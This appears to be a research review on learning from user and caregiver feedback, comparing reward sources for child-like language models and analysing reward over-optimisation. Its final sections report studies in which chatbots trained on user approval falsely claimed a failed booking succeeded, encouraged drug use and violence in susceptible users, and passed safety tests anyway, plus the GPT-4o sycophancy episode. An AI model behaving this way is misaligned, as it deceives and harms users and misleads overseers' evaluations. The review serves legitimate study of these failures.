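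The main evidence against using the reply's content comes from Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They collected answers that had drawn negative feedback in two sets of chat logs, LMSYS and WildChat, and had GPT-4o-mini write better ones. In one version it was given the user's complaint, and in the other only the original request. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on the new answers. Because GPT-4o-mini wrote both versions, comparing them isolates the effect of the complaint's content better than a comparison with the original chatbot would.

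| Chat logs and model | MTBench, from scratch | MTBench, with feedback | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

On MTBench, which has 80 short questions written by people, learning from the reply's content helped in three of four cases and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, whose real requests average about 500 tokens, it made results worse in all four. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that long requests already spell out what the user wants. A model trained to guess what users leave unsaid may follow those instructions less closely.

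The training examples support this explanation. If a user asks for a plot and later asks for a label on the y-axis, the new answer includes the label, but the prompt contains no request for one. A reward model rated the feedback-based version of the LMSYS answers higher only 19% of the time when given the original request alone, and 48% of the time when also given the complaint.

Training Vicuna only on whether feedback in LMSYS was positive or negative left its MTBench score at 6.09 and lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3. Models trained this way didn't learn from GPT-4o-mini's answers, so their scores can't show whether this signal is better or worse than what the feedback says.

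Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation. In their tests on planted errors, a stronger Gemini model acting as judge preferred the corrected answer in just 54.6% of the cases where Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error only when it had feedback. Judges did worse on errors that a model could not fix unaided, which might explain why feedback looked less useful on the harder benchmark.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' evidence from real conversations is weaker. The judge chose the answer that an automatic check had labeled as better in 34% of cases for one model and 54% for the other, but the check agreed poorly with human annotators (0.24 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). They also trained no models, so they haven't shown that a better judge would eliminate the WildBench losses.

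### Why real follow-ups are noisy

Much of what users write after an answer isn't a correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge whether each piece of real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% passed. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has added a preference. A model trained to treat this as an error might start giving everyone vegan recipes. Liu, Zhang and Choi did not remove such cases, which could explain part of their WildBench result.

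Li and colleagues split each message into parts and sort them by their relation to the original task. In real conversations, about 19% of the parts were requirements that any good answer had to meet, 43% were optional refinements, and 38% gave no reliable direction for improvement. Their method trains the model's default behaviour only on the requirements and uses a separate component to determine when a refinement applies. On MemoryBench, this raised Ministral3-14B's score from 49.8 to 53.2, while training the default behaviour on both requirements and refinements raised it only to 51.1.

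Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users and 50.4% of tasks with real ones. The gap barely changed when they matched the two groups by task type, so results from simulated conversations probably overstate what the same method would achieve with real users.

Praise is unreliable too. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that prompts followed by positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random ones, and that users often praised a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. Feedback is also hard to detect. When they tested their automatic labels on fully annotated conversations, only about 30% of the messages labeled as negative feedback were labeled correctly. If the training data had a similar error rate, many of the messages treated as complaints in their experiment were ordinary ones, and the experiment is weaker evidence about the value of real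 complaints.

### What a child-like model lacks

Hindsight training works only if the model can already act on a complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that the signal is weaker in smaller or less instruction-tuned models, although Qwen3-4B, their smallest, had both the largest single gain and the clearest loss. Even chatbots much larger than a child-like learner have responded poorly to complaints. In the LMSYS logs, where Vicuna-13B generated most of the answers, a reward model given the user's complaint scored the chatbot's second attempt above its first only 58% of the time.

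The two-layer model in the caregiver studies never learned to follow instructions. If "Hm?" in the prompt doesn't change the model's probabilities, the hindsight signal is zero. The signal could even have the wrong sign, because a model trained on full transcripts may learn that "Hm?" often goes with unclear sentences and then assign an unclear sentence a higher probability when the prompt contains "Hm?".

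A short clarification request such as "Hm?" also contains little information, so reducing it to an estimated probability loses much less than reducing "I said YES or NO only" to a score would. But a reply such as "You need some milk?" supplies the word the child left out. To learn directly from such a reply, the model would have to compare the reply with the sentence it had produced and recognise the added word as a correction.

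Zhao and colleagues' method doesn't require the learner to interpret the reaction, since the label comes from the simulator. But it needs several attempts at the same task, a partner who reacts to each one, and a way to verify the result. A customer-service system can check whether the right change reached the database. An archive of family conversations provides no way to check whether a child's sentence was grammatical, so the caregiver's reaction would have to be the main objective.

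## Which replies help, and whether the model learns grammar from them

If caregivers' reactions are the only source of reward, it matters which reactions researchers count. The first caregiver experiment rewarded sentences that were unlikely to draw a clarification request, but replies differ in many other ways. A child who says "I eat" might hear "okay", "what?", "that's amazing!" or "Mommy eats too". Liu and colleagues built rewards from four kinds of feedback and used each to train the same learner with the same PPO settings.

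### How the four kinds of feedback become labels

Communicative feedback consists of clarification requests and acknowledgments, and each got its own reward model.

Structural alignment means that the caregiver reuses the pattern of the child's sentence, possibly with other words. Software tags every word with its part of speech and lists the pairs of neighbouring tags in each utterance. The label is

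alignment = number of pairs in both utterances / number of pairs in the utterance that has more

If a child says "I want juice", the part-of-speech pairs are pronoun–verb and verb–noun. The reply "you want milk now" contains both, plus noun–adverb, so the label is 2/3, or 0.67. Liu and colleagues give "I eat" and "Mommy eats too" as an example of alignment, but the formula is stricter, and that exchange should score 0 because "I" is a pronoun and "Mommy" is a noun.

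Semantic contingency is how closely a reply stays with the child's topic and meaning. A small language model converts the child's utterance and the reply into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meanings. The label is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with negative values set to 0. Utterances that mean nearly the same thing score close to 1.

Affective feedback is warmth or approval in the caregiver's reply. The label comes from an emotion classifier's probabilities for supportive, approving and warm emotions in the caregiver's words.

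### Which rewards made sentences more grammatical

Small models trained with reinforcement learning can turn out quite different by chance, so Liu and colleagues pretrained the learner with three random seeds, fine-tuned each of those models with three seeds, and sampled from each fine-tuned model with three more. This gives 27 samples of up to 10,000 utterances for each combination of reward and amount of pretraining.

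Two automatic graders then scored the utterances. The main one, ChildCG, is a classifier that Nikolaus and colleagues trained on hand-labelled child speech. In their tests, its best version correctly labelled 87% of grammatical utterances and 72% of ungrammatical ones, and it labelled 15% of the ungrammatical ones as grammatical. It worked clearly better when it was given the preceding conversation. The learner's sentences have no preceding conversation, so fragments can't count as good answers, and a reward that produces complete sentences may look better than it would in a real dialogue.

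The other grader uses a general-purpose model for correcting grammatical errors. Its scores showed largely the same trends, so the results are unlikely to be specific to ChildCG.

The table gives the percentage-point change in the probability that ChildCG grades a sentence as grammatical, compared with the models that had only been pretrained. The estimates control for utterance length and made-up words.

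| What the reward favoured | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| No clarification request | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgment | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Affective feedback | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Semantic contingency | −9.2 | −6.1 |

For communicative feedback as a whole, the estimates were +3.3 and +2.4, and the second fell short of the usual 5% significance level.

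Liu and colleagues tested each reward against the baseline but not against the other rewards. Their significance levels imply standard errors of roughly 1.5 points, so structural alignment leads clarification requests by about two standard errors at each size, which is decent but not conclusive evidence. At 10 million words, the gap between clarification requests and acknowledgments is only about one standard error, so acknowledgments may not be worse. The uncertainty is probably a bit larger than these estimates, because the statistical model treats every generation run as independent even though nine runs share each pretrained model.

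### Why alignment helped and contingency hurt

Liu and colleagues suggest that caregivers, as competent speakers, reuse more of a child's sentence when it is well-formed. A reward for alignment would then reinforce grammatical structures even if caregivers don't mean to teach them. In support of this, an earlier corpus study found that caregivers' structural alignment predicted later growth in children's grammar.

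This seems to conflict with the finding of Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman that adults repeat ill-formed sentences more often than well-formed ones. The formula for alignment may explain the difference. If a child says "I need some milk" and the caregiver replies "You need some milk?", the two sentences share all three tag pairs and the label is 1. If the child says "Need some milk" and the caregiver gives the same reply, the reply contains a pronoun–verb pair that the child's sentence lacks, and the label falls to 0.67. A repetition that corrects the child therefore gets a lower label than one that repeats a well-formed sentence.

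The missing word barely affects semantic contingency, because the child's sentence means the same thing with or without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may explain the measure's negative effect. Caregivers often reformulate children's errors, repeating the sentence in a correct form with the same meaning. A well-formed sentence needs no reformulation, so the caregiver can move on, and the reply may be less similar to what the child said. A reward model trained on such exchanges could score sentences with errors higher than correct ones.

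Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could easily check it in the archive by comparing the average contingency label after grammatical and ungrammatical child utterances. If the average is higher after ungrammatical utterances, the explanation holds.

A second possible cause is that words such as "is" and "the" contribute little to a sentence's topic, so including them does little to raise a reward for similar meaning. Models fine-tuned on this reward used more content words than the baseline and produced ungrammatical sentences such as "he a lion".

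The weak result for acknowledgments is more surprising, because *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* found that caregivers acknowledge grammatical utterances more often than ungrammatical ones. The label may be too broad. "Okay" can show that the caregiver understood, but it can also grant a request, and whether the caregiver grants it depends on what the child asked for.

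Length alone can't explain the loss of grammaticality under affective feedback, because the estimates control for it. Affective feedback did make utterances longer, which gives a speaker more chances to make mistakes. Liu and colleagues think warm replies may encourage children to vocalise more, and contingent replies may help with vocabulary. The models trained on contingency did use a wider range of words than those trained on the other kinds of feedback.

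### What the minimal-pair tests found

The model's better output may not show that it can tell whether a new sentence is correct, because the model generated the sentences itself. It could be repeating a few safe patterns, as a tourist who has memorised twenty phrases can speak almost without errors.

Minimal pairs remove that choice. Fourtassi uses the pair "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping". Guessing would score 50%. BLiMP contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering 12 kinds of grammatical phenomenon, according to Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon's *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026). They report that humans score close to 90% and that the best model in their review scored 81% after training on 10 million words.

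In Liu and colleagues' experiments, no caregiver reward reliably raised scores on BLiMP or Zorro. *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* had already reported the same result for clarification requests, and Padovani and colleagues found no gain with simulated partners. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs, which puts its sampling error at only about 0.2 points, so the lack of improvement isn't due to too few test items.

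Liu and colleagues also checked whether their procedure could raise these scores at all. They trained an artificial reward model, the topline reward, to classify sentences from BLiMP and Zorro as grammatical or ungrammatical. With this reward, the learner improved on both benchmarks and produced more grammatical sentences.

No caregiver could provide such a reward, and the reward model had learned from the test sentences. But during fine-tuning the learner received only scores for its own utterances, never the test sentences, and the effect still carried over to sentences it had not written. Rewarding a model's utterances can therefore change its performance on minimal pairs. It remains unclear why caregivers' feedback did not.

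### Good output without good scores

Production and minimal-pair scores can also diverge without any reinforcement learning. In *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026) trained the same kind of model on different texts of 10 million words each. Each model then completed 100 sentence openings, half from children's speech and half from educational web pages, and another language model judged whether the completions were acceptable.

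| Training text | Acceptable, child openings | Acceptable, web openings | BLiMP | Zorro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caregivers' speech | 92.8% | 44.1% | 63.7% | 73.8% |
| Educational web text | 44.1% | 21.1% | 68.0% | 76.6% |
| Web text, at most six words per sentence | 59.9% | 38.2% | 61.9% | 68.7% |

Of the three models, the one trained on ordinary web text had the best benchmark scores but wrote the worst text. A tenth of the way through training, it completed "I like to play with my" with "be a few of the world", while the model trained on caregivers' speech completed it with "toys".

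Part of the gap arises because the web-trained model produced much longer sentences. But the model trained on short web sentences was still 33 points behind the caregiver-trained one on child openings.

Whether good output counts as knowing grammar depends partly on what one thinks grammar is. Bunzeck and Zarrieß draw on usage-based linguistics, which holds that children start with frames and only later form general rules. Frames are frequent patterns with an open slot, such as "Give me the _". On this view, a child who can fill the slot in "that is a _" already knows some grammar. If grammar consists of general rules, filling the slot is very little evidence of knowing it, because the child may have learned the pattern whole.

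### The learner may only be choosing safer sentences

A model can improve its average by saying more of what it already gets right. Suppose half of its sentences follow simple patterns and are grammatical 90% of the time, while the other half are harder and succeed 50% of the time. The overall rate is 70%. If fine-tuning raises the share of simple sentences to 65%, the overall rate becomes

0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.76

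That is a gain of 6 points, about as large as the effect of structural alignment, even though the model is no better at either kind of sentence. Its minimal-pair scores could stay the same.

Controlling for length removes some of this effect, but sentences of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty. The alignment reward might also encourage safe choices directly, because a very common pattern is likely to appear in the caregiver's reply by coincidence, which raises the label regardless of the child's grammar. All four grammatical sentences that Liu and colleagues print for this reward follow the pattern of "he is a turtle".

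They could test this explanation by sorting their existing sentences by pattern and comparing the share of grammatical sentences within each pattern before and after fine-tuning. If the gain disappears within patterns, the learner has only changed which kinds of sentences it produces.

Liu and colleagues used several measures to limit the loss of variety in the output, including the KL penalty, a small bonus for less predictable output, and varied openings during training. They also argue that some narrowing should be expected when a model learns from negative evidence, because a learner that abandons ungrammatical options has fewer left. In support, they note that training with the topline reward produced the output with the lowest lexical entropy, meaning that it was concentrated on the fewest words, but also the clearest gains on the minimal pairs.

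This shows that a model can lose variety and still improve on the benchmarks, but not that it loses only errors. A model that replaces "he a lion" with "he is a lion" drops an error but can still produce sentences about lions, turtles and everything else. Lexical entropy measures the spread of words, so a large fall suggests that the model has also lost some good sentences. The topline could improve despite this loss because its reward carried precise information about the test, which caregivers' feedback lacks.

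### The tests may not cover the errors that children make

Caregivers can react only to errors that children make, and PPO mainly affects the kinds of sentences the model produces. If the benchmarks test other errors, even a reward that taught grammar well could leave the scores unchanged.

Fourtassi reports that at least 40% of children's errors leave out an obligatory element, and that BLiMP and Zorro do not target this error profile. The mismatch can be large. In the annotations by Nikolaus and colleagues, missing subjects, verbs and objects alone make up 38.8% of the errors, but wrong subject-verb agreement, the error in the pair about the dogs in the park, accounts for only 3.4%.

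Liu and colleagues' models also have a vocabulary of at most 5,000 whole words, all from caregivers' speech, so they presumably can't tell many of BLiMP's words apart. This should matter much less for Zorro, which uses only words from CHILDES, but the rewards didn't help on Zorro either.

Some evidence also suggests that scores on the benchmarks depend little on whether a model is trained on the kind of language children hear. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. If replacing the entire training text doesn't change the score, a few thousand steps of noisy feedback might not either. Bazin and colleagues instead conclude from such results that language models and children learn in different ways.

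The lack of gains is still informative despite the mismatch. Liu and colleagues value minimal pairs because they test a learner on sentences unlike those that earned a reward. A learner that had learned something general about subjects and verbs might be expected to do at least slightly better on agreement. Whatever the model learned from feedback, if anything, doesn't seem to have generalised that far. Liu and colleagues consider it too early to conclude that the feedback taught no general grammar, since existing tests cover only some of the ways a learner could generalise.

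### The feedback may be too weak or too narrow

Benchmarks count right answers, so they can miss a small improvement. With the average reward gap of 0.047 and β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies the probability of a correct sentence relative to an incorrect one by about 1.6. This corrects the learner's answer if it originally gave the incorrect sentence 1.3 times the probability of the correct one, but if the incorrect sentence was three times as probable, the score stays the same.

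Free output has no such threshold, because every change in probability affects how often a sentence appears. That could explain why the rewards improved output but not benchmark scores. Researchers could check the existing models for a shift that doesn't show up in the benchmark scores by averaging the difference in log probability over all pairs instead of counting correct answers. If the difference had grown, the models would have learned something from the feedback.

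The calculation assumes that the reward gap applies to the errors in the test. For errors that don't hinder understanding, such as "He want cake", the gap may be close to zero. More data would help if the feedback is weak, but not if it contains no information about the error.

The topline result can't show which of these is the problem. Its labels were accurate, unlike those from caregivers' replies, and covered exactly the errors in the tests. Either advantage could have produced the gains.

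### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Liu and colleagues propose collecting the errors that children and models actually make and building new tests around them. For example, a test pair could be "Is it hot?" and "Is hot?". To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would also need a second reward based on accurate labels for the same errors. They could train it on the utterances Nikolaus and colleagues labelled by hand.

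One copy of the learner would get the reward based on real clarification requests, and another would get the accurate one. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results on the new pairs:

| Explanation | Reward from clarification requests | Reward from accurate labels |
|---|---|---|
| The learner only chooses safer sentences | No gain | No gain |
| BLiMP and Zorro cover the wrong errors | Gain | Gain |
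| The feedback is too weak | No gain | Gain |
| The feedback is too narrow | Gain only on errors that prompt requests | Gain on all the errors |

Several explanations could be partly true, in which case the results would fall between these patterns.

Sentences with a missing word have an advantage in scoring, because every additional word lowers a sentence's probability. "Is hot?", for example, is one word shorter than "Is it hot?". Comparing each pair before and after fine-tuning cancels this advantage, as long as the reward hasn't made the learner favour longer sentences in general. Testing pairs of correct sentences that differ by one optional word, such as "I want the ball" and "I want the red ball", would show whether it has.

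Half of the test pairs should use patterns that the fine-tuned learner rarely produces. If it improved only on the patterns it often produces, it might have learned those few patterns better without learning that English sentences need a subject.

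## What goes wrong when a model optimises predicted replies

Chai used its reward model to pick the best of four replies, and users wrote more, so the model's predictions were reliable enough for that amount of selection. PPO can change a model much further, and no caregiver has reacted to the sentences that the fine-tuned learners produce. The reward can then keep rising while the ability it is meant to measure doesn't improve. Padovani and colleagues, for example, report that the reward based on the teacher's probability rose consistently while the model's BLiMP score fell from 56.1% to 55.1%.

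### Three faults that look alike

A poor label, errors in the predictions, and optimisation that selects for those errors can all raise the reward without any real improvement, and each needs a different remedy.

A label can be a poor proxy even if the reward model predicts it perfectly. For example, if caregivers rarely ask "what?" after the ungrammatical "He want cake", a perfect predictor gives that sentence a high score. Similarly, a provocative message that gets an angry answer scores well on the "replied" label. More data and a larger reward model would only make the policy better at maximising the flawed label.

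A reward model makes prediction errors because it has to score sentences unlike those in its training data. Some scores are too high and others too low. If the language model never changed and the errors had no overall bias, they would roughly cancel out in the average score.

Optimisation stops prediction errors from cancelling out, because it reinforces any sentence with a high score, including one whose score is high by mistake. Best-of-N selection is the simplest example. Suppose that real quality and prediction error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what to expect from the candidate with the highest predicted quality.

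| Number of candidates | Predicted quality of the winner | Real quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The winner is on average half as good as it looks, but more selection still improves real quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this regressional Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. This effect alone would never make real quality fall. Quality can fall when, for example, the reward model's errors grow as outputs become more unusual, which the paper calls extremal Goodhart. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

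### Distribution shift in the caregiver method

Liu and colleagues train the reward model on children's utterances, but the learner has been trained only on adults' utterances. Before fine-tuning, it produces sentences such as "have you not any other little boys?", which few toddlers would say. Its mistakes also differ from those of children, who often leave out a word, whereas the learner can produce complete sentences that make no sense, such as "he is the name of the little girl". A caregiver would probably ask "what?", but the reward model may have had few similar examples from which to learn that reply.

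The shift can be even wider. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025), the call for a competition in training language models on limited text, describes a baseline that uses the same kind of child-trained reward model. In this baseline, the reward model scores models pretrained on the competition's corpus, which also contains books, subtitles and encyclopedia articles.

Leaving out the conversation causes a less obvious shift. The score for "mhm, it is" estimates how caregivers reacted when children said such things, presumably after a question, but the learner produces the sentence with no question before it. Even a perfectly accurate average over children's conversations would therefore be the wrong score, because the learner doesn't produce sentences in the same contexts as children do.

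The reward model also stays frozen while the policy changes. Its low error on held-out data doesn't show that it can score the policy's later output, because the held-out data are also children's utterances. The reward model ends in a plain linear layer, which can output any number, and the researchers left score clipping off, so it can predict impossible probabilities above 1. It would be easy to check whether fine-tuning produced many sentences with such scores, which would be a sign that the policy was producing text for which the predictions no longer make sense.

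Liu and colleagues stop a run when the reward no longer rises and keep the checkpoint with the highest mean reward. If real quality peaks before the reward does, this rule picks a checkpoint from after the peak. The damage can't have been severe for clarification requests, since the output still scored as more grammatical than the baseline's under ChildCG, which wasn't used in training. But an earlier checkpoint might have done better, and if so, the published gains understate what a model can learn from the feedback. Grading sentences from several checkpoints of each run would settle this without new data from caregivers.

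### What the sample outputs can and can't show

Liu and colleagues print eight sentences from the model that learned to avoid clarification requests. ChildCG graded four as grammatical: "i don't know.", "can you see it?", "can't you?" and "mhm, it is." The ungrammatical ones include "look at that isn't it?" and "see you shouldn't?".

Three of the four grammatical sentences look like safe stock phrases. "I don't know" is easy to understand whatever the topic. "Can't you?" usually comes at the end of a longer sentence, and "mhm, it is" only works as an answer. A model could easily avoid the reply "what?" by saying such things more often.

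Eight example sentences aren't enough to show that this happened. Each sample contained up to 10,000 utterances, and the paper doesn't report how often the formulas appeared or how the researchers chose the examples. Caregivers also say "I don't know" a lot, so the model may have said it just as often before fine-tuning.

A rise in formulas would not prove that the reward model made a mistake either. Caregivers may really be unlikely to ask for clarification after "I don't know", in which case the prediction is right and the problem is that the label rewards formulas. Children must have said "I don't know" many times in the archive, so it could show how often caregivers then asked for clarification. If they asked more often than predicted, the reward model overrates formulas. This check isn't possible for "see you shouldn't?", which probably occurs nowhere in the archive.

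### Why more optimisation can make real quality fall

Reward over-optimisation means optimising a predicted reward so far that performance on the real objective gets worse. Measuring it with people is expensive, since they would have to judge the output at every stage. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human judgements with the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell.

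Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-N: R = d(α − β·d)

PPO: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α reflects how much the optimisation helps early on, and β reflects how fast that benefit erodes. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For PPO, it returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, so quality declines more gradually. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed that it held at N = 60,000.

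Larger reward models and more training data both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It stopped the model sooner as it moved away from its starting point, but it did not raise the gold reward at a given distance, though this may depend on the experimental settings.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

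More recent work connects the safe distance to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, the data can't support further optimisation, and moving on risks exploiting errors.

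They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and much smaller imitations trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain with clean labels, and about 95% when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. A curve based on log M without the square root fitted almost as well in several cases, so the exact shape is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns.

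If the formula applied to caregivers' replies, collecting ten times as many as the 475,237 used in the first caregiver experiment would raise the achievable gain by only about 8%. The real figure could be quite different, because Aouad and colleagues studied comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, which carry more information than a single reply such as "what?". They also used best-of-N and an idealised version of KL-penalised training, and left tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

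All these experiments treat the gold reward as the truth, so they cover prediction errors and how optimisation finds them, but not poor labels. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study.

### How far best-of-N and PPO move a model

The KL divergence of best-of-N selection follows from the ranks of the replies. Let u be the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher than a given one. For a single random reply, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N candidates falls below u only if all N do, which has probability uᴺ, so its density is N·uᴺ⁻¹. The original density is 1, which means that selection multiplies a reply's probability by N·uᴺ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor for the winners:

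KL = log N + (N − 1) · E[log u]

For the winner, log u averages −1/N, which gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Chai's four candidates give 0.64 nats, and the 20 that Pang and colleagues sampled give 2.05.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no two candidates are the same. If a model has just two replies, equally likely, and one scores higher, best-of-4 moves the model by 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. No number of candidates can move it by more than 0.69 nats. Long chatbot replies rarely repeat, so the formula should be close for them. It would overstate the change for a child-like model that often says "i don't know".

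Liu and colleagues set a target of 6 nats for PPO. They use Hugging Face's TRL library, whose adaptive controller sums the log-probability differences over an utterance's tokens and then averages over the batch. The target therefore applies to a whole utterance, as the best-of-N figures do. By the formula, best-of-N would need about 1,100 candidates to reach 6 nats.

The caregiver policy is not necessarily as heavily optimised as best-of-1,100. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, partly because a policy can drift in ways that don't affect the reward. They advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

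Suppose that 60% of a model's sentences are grammatical. Discarding all the ungrammatical ones and keeping the grammatical ones in the same proportions moves the policy by log(1/0.6), or about 0.51 nats. Raising the grammatical share to only 65% moves it by about 0.005 nats. If a policy really moved by 6 nats, nearly all of that would come from changes in which grammatical and ungrammatical sentences it says, and hardly any from a change in the share that are grammatical.

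Some of that movement may be harmless, such as talking more about ducks and less about trucks, but it leaves plenty of room for a shift towards formulaic replies. The controller also encourages movement, since it weakens the penalty whenever the policy has moved less than the target. Liu and colleagues don't report how far their policies moved, and a run that stopped early may have ended well short of 6 nats.

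### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots directly on user feedback, without a reward model. Language models simulated the users and gave thumbs up or down. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), raises the probability of replies marked good and lowers that of replies marked bad. After each round, the updated chatbot talked to the simulated users again and received new feedback.

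The chatbot began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had safety training and behaved well in almost all test situations. In one situation, it tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted approval for them.

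At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible and described them in the prompt as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still identified the susceptible users when the description didn't call them gullible. On standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model.

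The main fault in this experiment was the label, the simulated users' approval, which was a bad guide to their interests. The chatbot received that approval directly, so it didn't need to exploit a badly trained predictor. Because the researchers wrote the susceptible users into the experiment, it can't show how common such people are or how they would react, but it does show that an optimiser can find them. Paid annotators are harder to target in this way, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

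A milder version of this happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that an update of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explained that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback. It has not published a comparison of the model with and without the new reward, so it is uncertain how much of the change came from the ratings.

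*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes why testing did not stop the update. Offline tests missed the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but they had been told to assess tone and style, not sycophancy. Favourable reactions in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users, persuaded the model's developer to launch. The training reward and the launch decision therefore both relied on what users liked in the short term. Choosing a PPO checkpoint by its reward has the same weakness.

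### Fresh reactions and ensembles

Retraining the reward model on reactions to the policy's new outputs addresses distribution shift directly. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their PPO formula. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward increases by

β · d · log k

Four stages would add about 1.39·β·d. This estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. It can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. The loss from ordinary noise, which affects α, stays the same.

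A chatbot company can collect such reactions simply by deploying the new model. Pang and colleagues suggest this for their rerankers, most of which asked users for information more often than the original chatbot did. If users find the extra questions annoying, their next replies will show it. Researchers in the caregiver studies would have to recruit parents to collect such reactions.

However, collecting new reactions doesn't fix a poor label. Williams and colleagues collected new feedback in every round, and the chatbot's behaviour still got worse over the rounds. Even a perfectly up-to-date reward model would have learned that the susceptible users liked the harmful advice.

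An ensemble consists of several reward models trained separately, for example from different random starting points. They tend to disagree about unfamiliar sentences, so a cautious reward can use the lowest of their scores. These scores are invented:

| Sentence | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "i need some milk" | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| "there doesn't" | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

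The bad sentence has a slightly higher average score, but the good one has a clearly higher lowest score. Ensembles would take little compute to try in the caregiver studies, where the reward models are small. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which ensembles or similarly cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, though according to the title of one, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

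Ensembles of reward models fail when all the members make the same mistake, which is likely if they learn from the same child utterances without context. They could also make the formula problem worse. The members will agree most about common sentences, so a reward that penalises disagreement further favours replies like "i don't know".

### Combined signals and human checks

A second signal can penalise faults that the first does not measure. Chai's combined target had the best retention of the three, and Pang and colleagues selected less controversial messages when they added the tone of the user's reply as a signal. The weight given to each signal also matters because, as the GPT-4o update showed, a useful new signal can weaken the effect of an older one that was restraining the model's behaviour.

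Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards of this kind. One was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to stop the harmful behaviour, but it improved scores on safety tests. Those tests could therefore make a chatbot trained this way look safer than it is.

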